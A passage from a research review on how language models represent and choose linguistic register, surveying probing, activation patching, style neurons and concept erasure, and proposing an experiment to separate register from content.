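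In *Lost in the Request* (2026), rewording users' requests formally lowered the success of GPT-5.6-terra by 13.9 and 12.2 points on two tests of using software tools, and made no significant difference on questions about emails. A correlation between formal text and accuracy doesn't explain these drops well, because it would lead us to expect formal requests to help. The rewording may have obscured what the user wanted, which would mean it changed the content as well as the tone.

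The reply also fails when tone consists partly of content. If a friendly answer advises the user to take care, a better vector or cleaner training data couldn't remove the advice and keep all the friendliness, because the advice is part of what makes the answer friendly. This problem doesn't arise when *child* replaces *kid* in a sentence about starting school, but none of these experiments tested a pair like that.

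## Is register settled before, with or after the choice of word?

The effects of tone on facts suggest that a model takes register into account early, but they don't show when it chooses the register of the next word. Existing experiments show much more about when a model detects that a message is chatty than about when it chooses between *kid* and *child*. Much of the evidence on the order in which a model chooses register and word therefore comes from the related problems of rhyme, the choice of language, and Japanese verb forms.

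### What a layer sweep measures

In a *layer sweep*, a researcher applies the same activation patch at each layer in turn and records where its effect begins or ends. The meaning of the result depends on which position in the text the researcher patches.

In their translation experiments, Dumas and colleagues patched two positions, one of which was the last token. Copying the last token's state in the earliest layers had no effect, because the layers above could still get information from the original prompt through attention. In higher layers, the copied state already contained a result, such as "answer in Italian", and later layers kept it. So the layer where patching starts to change a property of the output, such as its language, is roughly the layer by which the last position holds that property.

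They also patched the word to be translated, replacing the states for "lemon" with those for "book" from a chosen layer upwards. The model translated "book" if the replacement began at any layer from 0 to 15, and "lemon" if it began later, because attention had already carried the concept to the last position by layer 16. Patching the last position began to change the concept at about the same depth.

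A large effect in the lowest layers means much less. At the bottom of the stack, a word's state is just its embedding, so copying it is the same as typing a different word. Copying the states at every position makes the problem worse. Write $H_\ell$ for all the states after layer $\ell$, and $G_\ell$ for everything the model computes from there on. If a chatty message and a formal letter have the same number of tokens, then copying the message's states into the letter gives

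$$G_\ell(H_\ell^{\text{message}}) = \text{the model's output on the message}$$

at every layer. The sweep would show the maximum effect from bottom to top, even in a model that settled register at one particular layer.

*Represented but Ignored* (2026) includes controls for both problems. It examines how models that accept speech respond to a speaker's voice, such as an intonation that turns a statement into a question. Patching the position where the model answers had almost no effect at layer 1. Patching the same position at layer 26 of a Qwen model moved the answer in the expected direction, whichever of the two recordings supplied the state. Patching all positions at that layer also moved the output, but sometimes in the wrong direction, perhaps because two recordings don't line up position by position.

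Emotional tone seems to follow a similar pattern. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) cites work from 2025 in which copying a model's internal states transferred the emotion of its output. Copying had no effect in early layers, succeeded clearly more often after a critical layer, and had a stable success rate around the middle layers. This suggests when the emotion becomes fixed, but researchers would need to run the same layer-by-layer test on content to tell whether emotion or content is settled first.

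### Detecting the wording of a prompt

Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, applied both probes and patching to differences in register. They had GPT-4 write two versions of real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters. One version used more features that sociolinguists associate with women, such as hedges, tag questions, and *we* in place of *I*. The other was more direct, which sociolinguists associate with men. GPT-4 then answered the hedged requests less formally. Its emails scored 60.2 on a measure of formality, compared with 63.1 for the direct requests.

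The study used 1,034 pairs of prompts to find where Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, represents the difference between the two kinds of wording. A probe for this difference performed at chance on the embeddings, but its accuracy was 96.2% at layer 1 and peaked at 98.8% at layer 5. It stayed above 96% through the last layer.

In the patching experiment, Van Koevering and Field replaced the activations from each hedged prompt with those from its direct counterpart, one layer at a time. They measured how much the next-token probabilities changed using the KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. The divergence was largest in layers 0 to 7, at 6.4 to 6.6, and was 5.9 at layer 15 and 5.4 at layer 22. They conclude that the wording acts mainly through the early layers, and they suggest intervening there to reduce the bias.

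The patching doesn't support such a precise location. We would expect a large effect at layer 0 from swapping the words of the prompt. The patch probably covered much of the prompt, because patching only the last position should have had a small effect at layer 0, as it did in the translation experiment. The paper doesn't say which positions they replaced or how they aligned prompts of different lengths. The effect also fades very little with depth and is still 83% of its maximum at layer 22.

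The KL divergence also counts any change in the next token, whether or not it involves register. In one example from the paper, the replies start with different words because the reply to the direct request opens with the email's subject line and the reply to the hedged request opens with an offer of help. Some rewrites also changed the request. One user had asked for help with an email to a professor, but the direct version says only that the user needs to send one.

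The probe is more informative, although its chance result on the embeddings is puzzling. Van Koevering and Field averaged the vectors over the whole prompt, and a prompt full of *maybe* and *sort of* should be easy to recognise from its words alone. Still, the information is clearly present by layer 5. Adding the probe's direction at that layer during generation made the text more hesitant, though doubling the amount added reduced the text to repetition.

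Information that is present early may not affect the model's replies. Van Koevering and Field also ended each prompt with a request to sign off with a typically male or female name. A probe for the gender of the name also peaked at layer 5, at 71.7%, but the names made no detectable difference to the replies.

### Neurons for style in the last layers

The best-known evidence for a late style step comes from an earlier study of Llama-3. Lai, Hangya and Fraser (2024), in *Style-Specific Neurons for Steering LLMs in Text Style Transfer*, looked for neurons in the model's feed-forward blocks that respond to only one of two styles. They ran texts in both styles through the 8-billion-parameter version and listed the neurons with the highest activations for each style. They then removed the neurons that appeared on both lists:

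$$N_{\text{formal}} = S_{\text{formal}} \setminus S_{\text{informal}}$$

Removing neurons shared between styles matters. When an existing method for finding language-specific neurons was applied to political texts, nearly 95% of the neurons it selected were common to Democratic and Republican styles.

Next, they asked the model to rewrite sentences in the opposite style while they held some of these neurons at zero. A classifier judged how often the result was in the target style:

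| Neurons switched off | Informal to formal | Formal to informal | Impolite to polite | Polite to impolite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 11.2% | 79.5% | 14.8% |
| Those for the original style | 80.5% | 13.6% | 80.1% | 19.4% |
| Those for the target style | 76.3% | 8.5% | 65.5% | 9.3% |
| Both | 78.4% | 9.3% | 73.5% | 10.4% |

Switching off the neurons for the original style helped a little, and switching off those for the target style did more harm, especially to politeness. The neurons therefore have some causal role in style, but every intervention also made the text less fluent. According to Lai and colleagues, the model strung together words in the target style whether or not they fitted the sentence.

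They repaired this by changing how the model picks words. Their method applies the unembedding to one of the last few layers as well as to the final one, and scores each word by how much its probability rises between the two:

$$\text{score}(w) = \log \frac{p_{\text{final}}(w)}{p_{\text{earlier}}(w)}$$

The model can choose only words that already have a high probability at the final layer. With this adjustment, its rewrites from informal to formal were slightly more fluent than the unmodified model's, and 80.8% were in the target style. The rewrites did not always keep the original meaning. For example, the model turned "It's hot, open the window" into "Do you mind if I open the window?", which is more polite but changes who opens the window.

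Most of the style neurons were in the last few layers, especially the final one, which is where they should be on the surface-filter view. But Lai and colleagues selected neurons by the size of their activations, so if activations are generally larger near the top, the method would find more neurons there for almost any property. They also switched the neurons off in all layers at once, and they acknowledge that they didn't test layers separately. The experiment therefore shows that the neurons affect style, but not whether they do so before, with or after the choice of word.

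Another of their measurements suggests that late changes are not specific to style. For each word in one formal rewrite, they compared the prediction at every layer with the final prediction. The rewrite added *it is* to an informal sentence about a film. The predictions for these two words moved towards their final form in the last five layers, but those for *and* and for a comma moved further, even though the paper points to larger late changes for words that mark the formal style. If the model settles every kind of word in its last layers, the late settling of formal words is weak evidence for a separate style step.

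### Rhymes and articles

Rhyme constrains the sound of a word, so it is no substitute for register. But researchers can use it to test whether a constraint on form can act before a model reaches the word it applies to. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) had models complete rhyming couplets and patched states in the first line. When they copied the state for *fear* into a line that ended in *fright*, one model finished the couplet with "and hoped that someone would appear".

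In the Qwen3 family, this patch became effective at about 4 billion parameters. At the best layer, 48% of the 4-billion-parameter model's completions rhymed with the copied word, as did 74% of the 32-billion-parameter model's. In Gemma-3 and Llama-3, the patch was effective at smaller sizes too. Patching the line break had almost no effect in 13 of the 14 models.

The first result calls for the same caution as any patch at an early layer. Copying the state for *fear* at layer 1 is nearly the same as changing the word, and a rhyme has to depend on the word it rhymes with. A model could leave that information at the position of *fear* and use it only when it reaches the end of the second line.

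The exception, Gemma-3-27B, is better evidence of preparation. Around layer 30 of its 62 layers, patching the last word stopped working and patching the line break began to work, peaking at 63% at layer 33. The model had moved information about the rhyme to the line break before writing any of the second line. Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads. They used only five pairs of prompts, with 20 completions per pair at each layer, but patching the line break clearly had a different effect in this model.

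Probes alone would have been misleading, because they could predict the coming rhyme from the line break in the largest model of every family, including models that did not use the information there.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how features influence one another in a larger model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a version with its feed-forward blocks replaced by a more interpretable approximation. After a first line about someone who "saw a carrot and had to grab it", features for the rhyming sound became active at the line break and activated features for *rabbit* and *habit*. Suppressing the *rabbit* features made the model write a line ending in *habit* instead, so the candidate word also influenced the words before it. In this poem, the constraint on sound came before the choice of word and narrowed the candidates.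 Lindsey and colleagues found features for candidate words in about half of the poems they examined.

A word can also influence the form of the one before it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave Qwen3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with *an*, a model has to anticipate *accountant* specifically, because the general idea of someone who keeps accounts also fits *bookkeeper*, which would need *a*. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for *accountant* were already active at the word *is*. Switching such features off made the correct *an* less likely, and strengthening them in sentences that a model had got wrong made it more likely.

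So this model can represent a particular word, not just a concept, one step before writing it. If it can anticipate that a word begins with a vowel, it may well anticipate the word's register too. Writing *an* before *infant*, for example, in effect rules out *kid* and *child*. Anticipating register along with the word would fit the joint view, at least for the moment just before writing. But the experiment doesn't show how the model arrived at *accountant*, and the model may have found the concept several layers before the word.

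### Does register work like a choice of language?

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of *small* in English, French and Chinese. In the first few layers at the last token position, some features represented the language. The languages shared features for "opposite" and "large", and other features near the output promoted the word for "large" in the right language.

The researchers could change each part separately. Replacing the early language features changed the language of the answer but left the task the same. Replacing the "opposite" features with "synonym" features produced a suitable synonym in each of the three languages, even though the "synonym" features came from an English prompt. But that replacement took six times the features' natural strength, so it may have pushed the model into an unusual state.

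Other studies have also found the late part of this process. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports shared representations in the inner layers and language-specific decoding later. *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) measured how highly each layer ranked the correct answer to a factual question, in English and in the language of the question. In Llama 2, both versions began to rise in the ranking at layer 12 and diverged only later, as the model adapted its answer to the target language.

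Here content seems to come before language, the reverse of what Dumas and colleagues found in translation. The two findings are compatible because they concern different events. Patching shows when the last position contains the instruction to answer in Italian, while the rankings show when the Italian word moves above its English equivalent. The first can happen much earlier than the second.

Fierro and colleagues moved such an instruction between sentences by copying the model's state at the last position of an English sentence into its run on a sentence in another language. When they did this at suitable layers, the model applied the English sentence's relation, such as "capital of", to the other sentence's subject and answered in English.

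If register worked the same way, early features would record that a message is casual, middle layers would represent "young human" in a form that casual and formal texts share, and later layers would combine the two into *kid*. The probe for hedged wording succeeded from layer 1, which is evidence for the first stage. The shared middle stage is a guess. Hanna and Ameisen found this kind of sharing between languages, with features for the English word *octopus* appearing in a Spanish task that called for *pulpo*, but they didn't test whether *kid* and *child* share features.

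The parallel is limited because a language is easier to infer than a register, and also because writers seldom choose between a word and its translation within one text. A parent, by contrast, may use both *kid* and *child* in one message. Learning small differences in how people use *kid* and *child* is therefore more useful to a model than learning differences in how they use *child* and *enfant*.

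Even a close parallel between register and language would only partly support the surface-filter view. The last features before the output that Lindsey and colleagues found each combined a meaning with a language, such as "large" in Chinese. The equivalent for register would be a feature for *kid* itself, which the model activates after choosing the concept. Register would then come late, as the surface-filter view holds, but as part of a particular word, as the joint view holds. The combined features might also be artifacts of the sparse dictionary, since such dictionaries tend to create them. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

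Little of the evidence on register shows whether it is settled before, with or after the choice of word. *A Universal Vibe?* finds that the shared slang features point in more similar directions at layer 20 than at layer 9, but it measures them at words already in Gemma's input rather than at words Gemma is choosing. The layers where steering works best don't show the order either, because style vectors have worked both when applied at three chosen layers and when applied at all layers.

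### Japanese honorifics

Japanese grammar often forces a choice of register where English lets a speaker stay neutral. For "eat", *taberu* is plain, *tabemasu* is polite to the listener, and *meshiagaru* shows respect for the person eating. *Tabemasu* adds an ending to the same stem as *taberu*, so a model that splits the word between stem and ending writes the content first and the politeness second. *Meshiagaru* is a different verb that expresses both eating and respect, much as *kid* expresses both "young human" and casualness.

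Florian Braun (2026), in *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models*, tested honorifics in TinySwallow-1.5B, a small Japanese model with 28 layers. Each of the 56 items had two scenarios that called for different levels of respect. In one scenario, for example, a junior employee speaks to a client's senior manager. At layer 15, a probe at the last token of the prompt distinguished the two kinds of scenario with 95.9% accuracy, compared with 64.1% for a random direction. The relevant information was therefore present in the model before it wrote the first token of the reply.

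That information may be about the people rather than the verb. The prompts describe who is speaking to whom, so a probe could do well by recognising a client or a manager, without detecting any plan to use a respectful form. Braun found a similar problem with polite refusals. A probe separated those scenarios with 95.3% accuracy, but the model's preferences hardly changed between them, and Braun attributes the probe's success partly to other differences between the prompts.

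For honorifics, Braun also compared the probabilities the model gave to a correct and an incorrect reply, and reports that the preferred reply changed with the scenario in 52 of 56 items (93%). This doesn't fit the other results, in which the model preferred the correct reply in 31 items under one scenario and 19 under the other. With those results, the preference can have changed in at most 50 items if the same reply is correct in both scenarios, and in at most 44 if the correct reply differs. The 93% may include items where the relative probabilities shifted too little to change the preferred reply. The scenario probably influences the model's choice of form, but the model often chooses the wrong one.

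Braun leaves patching to later work and makes no comparison with English. The location at layer 15 is also uncertain, because a simpler probe, based on the difference between average activations, did almost as well but peaked at layer 27. To tell whether the model chooses the honorific before or after it chooses the verb, Braun would also have needed to measure when the model determines that the sentence is about eating.

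## Which experiments would settle the question?

The single study proposed below could use existing methods to test both whether register has its own direction and when a model selects it. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) has already combined three of these methods (steering, erasure and a learned swap) to study how models represent whether an answer is correct. Research on register still lacks prompts that vary register and content separately, and measurements taken just before the model writes the word.

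### The materials

Sixty concepts would be enough for the study, each with a casual word and a more formal one, such as *kid* and *child* or *bike* and *bicycle*. Every prompt stops just before the word. Clues in the sentence identify the concept, but neither word appears in the prompt, because the model could then copy it. For example, "She pumped up the tyres, oiled the chain and rode off on her" could continue with either *bike* or *bicycle*.

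Both words in a pair should have the same number of tokens, ideally one, so that the model's choice can be read by comparing two scores. Few pairs will also match exactly in frequency and length, but the set can be balanced so that the casual word is rarer or longer (*telly* and *TV*) in as many pairs as it is more common or shorter.

Each concept appears in four topics, and each topic has a casual and a formal version. For example, a bicycle appears in a chatty message about an insurance claim and in a formal letter about a holiday. Half of the prompts mark register only by vocabulary, and the other half only by grammar, such as dropped subjects and contractions in the casual versions. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) tried to separate style from content in 20,000 news headlines by having a language model write pairs of headlines with the same style and different content.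 The model mostly kept the sentence structure when told to keep the style, and the "style" that the system learned was largely grammatical. A register direction found with one kind of marking should therefore also work on prompts with the other kind.

With three paraphrases of each, this makes 60 × 2 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 2,880 prompts, or 24 for each combination of concept and register.

Some prompts should also quote one register inside the other. A chatty message might end with "so the letter goes, 'We regret to inform you that your", and a formal report might quote a text message. The next word should then differ in register from most of the text before it, so researchers could distinguish a model's representation of the message as chatty from its choice of a casual word.

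Patching also requires pairs of prompts that line up token by token. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, did this with 45 sets of short Python programs, in which a comment or a name sometimes contradicted the code. They changed one or two places at a time, such as "even" to "odd", and kept the number of tokens the same in all four models they tested. Casual and formal sentences usually differ in length, so someone would have to edit the register prompts by hand.

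The main set should contain only pairs like *kid* and *child* that have the same denotation in the sentences used. Pairs like *fib* and *lie* or *skinny* and *slim* should go in separate sets, as should slang like *fire*, because the answer may differ for them.

### Step 1: split the variation

At each layer, the researchers record the state at the last token of every prompt. They then split it as in the interaction model, with an extra term $e$ for whatever is peculiar to one prompt:

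$$h_{c,r,k} = m + a_c + b_r + i_{c,r} + e_{c,r,k}$$

Here $c$ is the concept, $r$ the register and $k$ the individual prompt. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) splits activations in the same way for three variables at once. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) does it for words, with one part each for the word's class, the individual word and their interaction. It first divides every dimension by its standard deviation, because a few dimensions with extreme values would otherwise dominate the result.

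Suppose, with invented numbers, that the states have two dimensions and that averaging over prompts gives:

| Concept | Casual | Formal | Step from casual to formal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young human | (2.5, −1) | (3.5, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Bicycle | (−2.5, −1) | (−3.5, 1) | (−1, 2) |

The overall mean is zero. The content part is (3, 0) for "young human" and (−3, 0) for "bicycle", the register part is (0, 1) for formal and (0, −1) for casual, and the interaction is (0.5, 0) or (−0.5, 0). Their squared lengths are 9, 1 and 0.25, so content accounts for 88% of the variation, register for 10% and the interaction for 2%.

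The 2% is misleading, because most of the total comes from the difference between children and bicycles. A better measure is the interaction's share of everything that changes with register:

$$\frac{0.25}{1 + 0.25} = 0.2$$

A fifth of the effect of register is then specific to the concept. A share close to zero in the middle layers counts against the joint view, while a share above one half counts against a single shared direction, and so against the surface-filter view. The last few layers are less informative because the state there has to favour one particular word in any model.

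Noise makes the interaction look larger than it is. Suppose that individual prompts differ from the average for their concept and register by a squared distance of 6 on average. Averaging over 24 prompts reduces this to 0.25. With 60 concepts and two registers, 59/120 of the remaining noise goes into the interaction and only 1/120 into the register part. That adds about 0.12 to the interaction, so roughly half of a measured interaction of 0.25 would be noise. Researchers can avoid this by computing the interaction separately from two halves of the prompts and taking the dot product of the two results. Noise in one half is unrelated to noise in the other, so it averages out.

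The directions for register and content may not be perpendicular even if their interaction is small. In the language models that *Everyone Was Right* examines, the part for the individual word overlapped with the direction for its class 3.9 to 13.0 times as much as expected by chance. The researchers should therefore also report the angle between the register and content directions.

Pairs that differ in tone should also appear as both subjects and objects. In the formula that Zhang and McCoy propose, replacing one word with another changes the state by the same amount in every sentence where the word has the same role, but by a different amount in another role. If contempt works this way, replacing *dog* with *cur* will produce one consistent change when the word is a subject and a different consistent change when it is an object.

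### Step 2: test a register probe on new concepts

One test is to fit a register probe on 45 concepts, test it on the other 15, and repeat until every concept has been in the test group. A small drop in accuracy, from 95% on the training concepts to 93% on the new ones, would count against each word having its own register representation, while a drop to 60% would count against a shared direction.

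The quotation prompts matter most here, because a probe that only detects a chatty message should transfer perfectly to new concepts under either view. In the chatty message that quotes a formal letter, a probe for the register of the next word should output "formal" within the quotation. If it outputs "casual" at every layer, its success on new concepts doesn't show how the model chooses between *kid* and *child*.

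A probe may pass both tests using directions that agree only roughly, so its result is easier to interpret alongside the interaction share from step 1.

### Step 3: erase the shared register direction

Researchers can test whether the model uses what the probe detects by removing register from the state and letting the model continue. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) gives an exact method for this. It proves that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess at telling groups of vectors apart exactly when the groups have the same average. The method, also called LEACE, makes the averages equal while moving the vectors as little as possible.

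It works by rescaling the space so that the vectors vary equally in all directions, removing whatever correlates with the label there, and undoing the rescaling. For two registers, this comes down to subtracting a multiple of $v$, the difference between the formal and casual averages:

$$x' = x - \frac{v^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}\;v$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all the states and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which records how much they vary in each direction. The vector $v$ is the one researchers use for steering. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that LEACE removes at most one direction for a property with two values.

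The rescaling helps preserve content. Suppose that states have variance 4 along a content coordinate and variance 1 along a formality coordinate, that the two coordinates are uncorrelated, and that $v = (1, 1)$. If a state differs from the average only in content, by 4, ordinary projection would subtract (2, 2), while LEACE would subtract only (0.8, 0.8), because a large value on the content coordinate is weak evidence of register.

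After the erasure, the researchers train new classifiers to answer two questions. Can they still identify the concept? And within a single concept, can they still tell the states that lead to *kid* from those that lead to *child*? The numbers from step 1 show how the second answer could be yes. Erasing $v = (0, 2)$ removes the second coordinate and leaves these values on the first:

| Concept | Casual | Formal |
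|---|---|---|
| Young human | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Bicycle | −2.5 | −3.5 |

Both registers now average zero, so no linear classifier can detect register across the two concepts. But the two values still differ within each concept. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* distinguishes erasing a property overall, as here, from erasing it within each group. The only register information left after the overall erasure is the interaction, the part of register that is specific to particular concepts.

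Researchers can test this causally by erasing the shared direction $v$ and measuring how the model's word choices change. If the model still writes a word for a young human, but its odds of *kid* against *child* no longer depend on the register of the prompt, that counts against the joint view. If the odds follow the prompt as before, the model doesn't rely on $v$, which counts against the surface-filter view. It would also count against the surface-filter view if the model lost the concept itself. Researchers should compute $v$ from some concepts and erase it for others, because otherwise the test could succeed by removing differences between particular words.

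Erasing register at one layer isn't enough, because attention can bring it back from earlier positions. Belrose and colleagues dealt with this by applying LEACE at every layer in turn, a method they call concept scrubbing, and used it to measure how much language models rely on part-of-speech information. LEACE guarantees only that linear classifiers can't detect the erased concept, so a model could also keep its preference because it stores a shared register in a nonlinear form.

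Any erasure may disturb the model slightly, so erasure experiments need controls. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) compares each candidate steering direction with 100 random directions of the same length and 10 directions made from irrelevant token pairs. The same kinds of controls would work for erasure.

### Step 4: swap only the register

Erasing a direction tests whether the model depends on it, while swapping it between two runs tests whether it is enough to turn one word into its counterpart. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method for finding what to swap, *distributed alignment search* (DAS). The researcher first writes down a simple algorithm that the model might be following, then looks for parts of the activations that behave like the algorithm's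 variables, a strategy that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls "what-then-where". Here, the algorithm would store a concept and a register separately, then output the word that has both.

Suppose one run, the base, is about to produce *bicycle*, and another, the source, is about to produce *kid*. DAS learns a matrix $P$ with a few perpendicular columns of length one, and replaces only the part of the base state that lies along them:

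$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + PP^\top\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

According to the algorithm, swapping the register should now produce *bike*. Training adjusts $P$ to make the predicted answer more likely across many pairs of runs, while the model's weights stay fixed. The usual score, *interchange intervention accuracy*, is the share of swaps that give the output the algorithm predicts. The researcher usually chooses the number of columns, but *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced a version that learns it.

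A swap that changes the register may also change the concept, so it needs two scores. The benchmark that Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built for facts about cities, people and other things works this way. In one example, the model is processing a prompt about Paris, and the researcher swaps in the "continent" part of its state from a prompt about Tokyo. Asked for the continent, the model should now answer "Asia". The share of such successes is the *Cause* score. Asked what people in Paris speak, it should still answer "French", and the share of answers that stay the same is the *Iso* score. The *Disentangle* score is the average of the two. These are the results for Llama 2 7B:

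| What the researchers swapped | New cities, people etc. | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| SAE features | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Directions from DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Directions from DAS trained for both scores | 60.1% | 65.6% |

An average of 50% is less impressive than it looks, because a swap that did nothing would reach it with a Cause score of 0 and an Iso score of 100%. The register study should report the two scores separately. One word is enough to determine both:

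| Output after swapping the register of *kid* into the *bicycle* run | Register changed | Content stayed |
|---|---|---|
| *bike* | yes | yes |
| *bicycle* | no | yes |
| *kid* | yes | no |
| *child* | no | no |

It would count heavily against the joint view if *bike* is the usual result for concepts that $P$ was not trained on. The surface-filter view would be weakened if every swap strong enough to change the register also brings in the young human. Attributes can fail to separate even with training for both scores. In RAVEL, none of the five methods trained with labels could separate a city's country from its language, though continent and language could be separated. A failure at one layer wouldn't be conclusive, because the Iso score for a city's country rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16.

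Even if the swap succeeds, the "register" part could turn out to be a list of word identities. Geiger and colleagues trained a BERT model to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by one word, such as *taxi* and *car*. DAS found a part of the state that seemed to represent whether the first word implies the second, with 100% accuracy. But they could split that part into two smaller ones that identified the two words, with 97% to 98% accuracy. Testing the swap on new concepts would help rule out word identities, as would checking whether a piece of the learned part carries *kid* specifically.

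### Step 5: compare the layers

To find out whether the model determines concept or register first, the researchers use two kinds of prompt pair. One kind differs only in the clues to the concept (*tyres* and *chain* against *nursery* and *nappy*), and the other only in the markers of register. The researchers replace the states of the differing words from some layer upwards, as Dumas and colleagues did for translation, and look for the starting layer at which the replacement no longer affects the output. By that layer, the information has moved to later positions.

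Suppose the concept swap loses half its effect when it starts at layer 14, but the register swap doesn't lose half its effect until it starts at layer 20. The model then still depends on the markers of register after it has collected most of the information about the concept, as the surface-filter view predicts. If both swaps lose half their effect at the same layer, or the register swap does so first, that counts against the view that tone is added late. But this evidence is weaker, because a model could collect information about the register early and apply it late.

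Another complication is that information often passes through intermediate tokens before it reaches the last one. Abdelsalam and colleagues patched single positions in their Python programs, using models with 28 or 32 layers. The effect was strongest around layer 2 at the changed word, around layers 10 to 11 at a few tokens in between, and around layers 23 to 26 at the last token. A swap at the original words can therefore stop having an effect many layers before the information reaches the last position.

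The researchers should therefore also copy the whole last-position state from the *kid* run into the *bicycle* run at each layer. If the output is *child* at some layers between those that give *bicycle* and those that give *kid*, that counts against the joint view. If *bike* appears there instead, or the output switches directly to *kid*, that counts against the surface-filter view.

A change of register will shift the output much less than a change of concept, so each effect needs its own scale. The usual measure, the share of the gap between two runs that a patch restores, is misleading when the gap is small. If the runs differ by only 0.05 in the relevant score, a shift of 0.04 counts as an 80% effect. Abdelsalam and colleagues checked their results by excluding pairs with a gap below 0.10, and they patched in both directions.

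### What each outcome would mean

Steps 1 to 4 test geometry, and step 5 tests order. Real results are unlikely to fall neatly into one cell, so the table includes mixed ones:

| Geometry | Order | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Shared register direction | Concept first | The surface-filter view is right. |
| Shared register direction | Register first, or both together | Register is a separate ingredient, but the model doesn't add it late. |
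| Register specific to each word | Both together | The joint view is right. |
| Register specific to each word | Concept first | The model picks a concept and then one of its words as a unit. |
| Register specific to each word | Register first | Step 5 has probably detected the register of the message, not that of the next word. |
| Probe works on new concepts, but the preference for *kid* survives erasure | Any | Register has a shared part and a part specific to each word. Step 1 shows how large each is. |
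| Shared for *kid*, specific for *fib* or *fire* | Any | The answer depends on the word. |
| The swap works, but the probe fails on new concepts and erasure has no effect | Any | The training of the swap may have created the effect. |

The researchers should choose their cut-offs before they see the data, for example an interaction share below 0.2 for "shared" and above 0.5 for "specific". If the steps give different results, they should give more weight to erasure and swapping than to the variance split and the probe, because erasure and swapping test what the model uses.

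### What could go wrong

A swap can succeed through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how. Imagine a state with two coordinates. The first differs between casual and formal runs, but later layers ignore it. The second would change the output, but it is the same in both runs. Let the source state be (1, 0) and the base state (0, 0). Neither coordinate does anything when swapped by itself. But swapping along the diagonal between them gives

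$$h' = (0,0) + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,(1, 1) = (0.5,\ 0.5)$$

The second coordinate is now 0.5, a value it had in neither run, and the output changes. Training that rewards a change in output can find this diagonal, and the researcher would mistake it for the model's register direction. Makelov and colleagues found such a case inside a feed-forward block, and they argue that swaps in the residual stream are less vulnerable to this error.

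Directions learned by DAS can exaggerate an effect. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compared swapping a learned direction with swapping the whole state at the same place in six small models. The single direction had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of 18,221 places in the residual stream. At 4,300 places, it changed the output even though the whole state had no significant effect, but most of these changes were small. The usual training objective keeps rewarding larger effects, so they trained towards the effect of the whole state instead, which removed most of the excess. They recommend reporting every learned effect next to that of the whole state, and repeating the swap with attention held fixed to see how much of the effect depends on changes in attention.

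For register, that comparison needs a source run with the same concept, because copying the whole state from a *kid* run would also copy the concept of a child. The grid has casual and formal prompts for bicycle, and copying the whole state from the casual one into the formal one changes only the register. If this moves the log odds of *bike* against *bicycle* by 1.2, and copying the learned register part from the *kid* run moves them by 2.9, then 1.7 of the effect comes from training that part, not from the model.

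Shortcuts in patching cause a different kind of error. The usual fast approximation, *attribution patching*, estimates the effect of a patch from the model's gradient. The estimate assumes that the output changes in proportion to the size of the patch. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, show that most of the error comes from the way later layers respond:

$$\text{error} \approx \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H \delta$$

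Here $\delta$ is the change the patch makes and $H$ describes the curvature of the output score, so doubling the patch roughly quadruples the error. Across 14 combinations of model and task, the average error for the five most important components was between 7% and 69% of the full range of effects. One attention head in GPT-2 was the 7th most important but ranked 27th in the estimate. Zhang and Wang use the formula to flag unreliable estimates and correct them. The correction cut the error from 20% to 4% on one task with Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 53% to 49% on another.

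They changed single tokens, whereas a change of register involves many words and probably a larger $\delta$. The proposed study can avoid the problem by using exact runs, since 500 prompt pairs in a 32-layer model need only 16,000 of them per sweep. It would need estimates only to search for the individual attention heads that carry register.

Most of the steps measure the probabilities of particular words, so they don't need a judge. Longer answers do need one, and it may rate a text as casual because the text is about a party. *A Universal Vibe?* relied on its own authors and their acquaintances to check GPT-4o-mini's formality ratings. A better check would give the judge pairs of texts that differ only in register and pairs that differ only in topic, without saying which is which. A suitable judge's ratings would differ only within the register pairs.

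Results from one small model may not hold for others. Huang and colleagues tested only Llama 2 7B and urge researchers to repeat the benchmark on any new model. Model size can also affect the tools' results. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured the effect of a DAS direction at the final state relative to the effect of the whole input. Within three model families, this ratio grew by 16% to 29% from the smallest model to the largest. An apparent change in how larger models represent register could therefore come from the method. The study should cover several families and sizes and include the whole-state comparison for each model.

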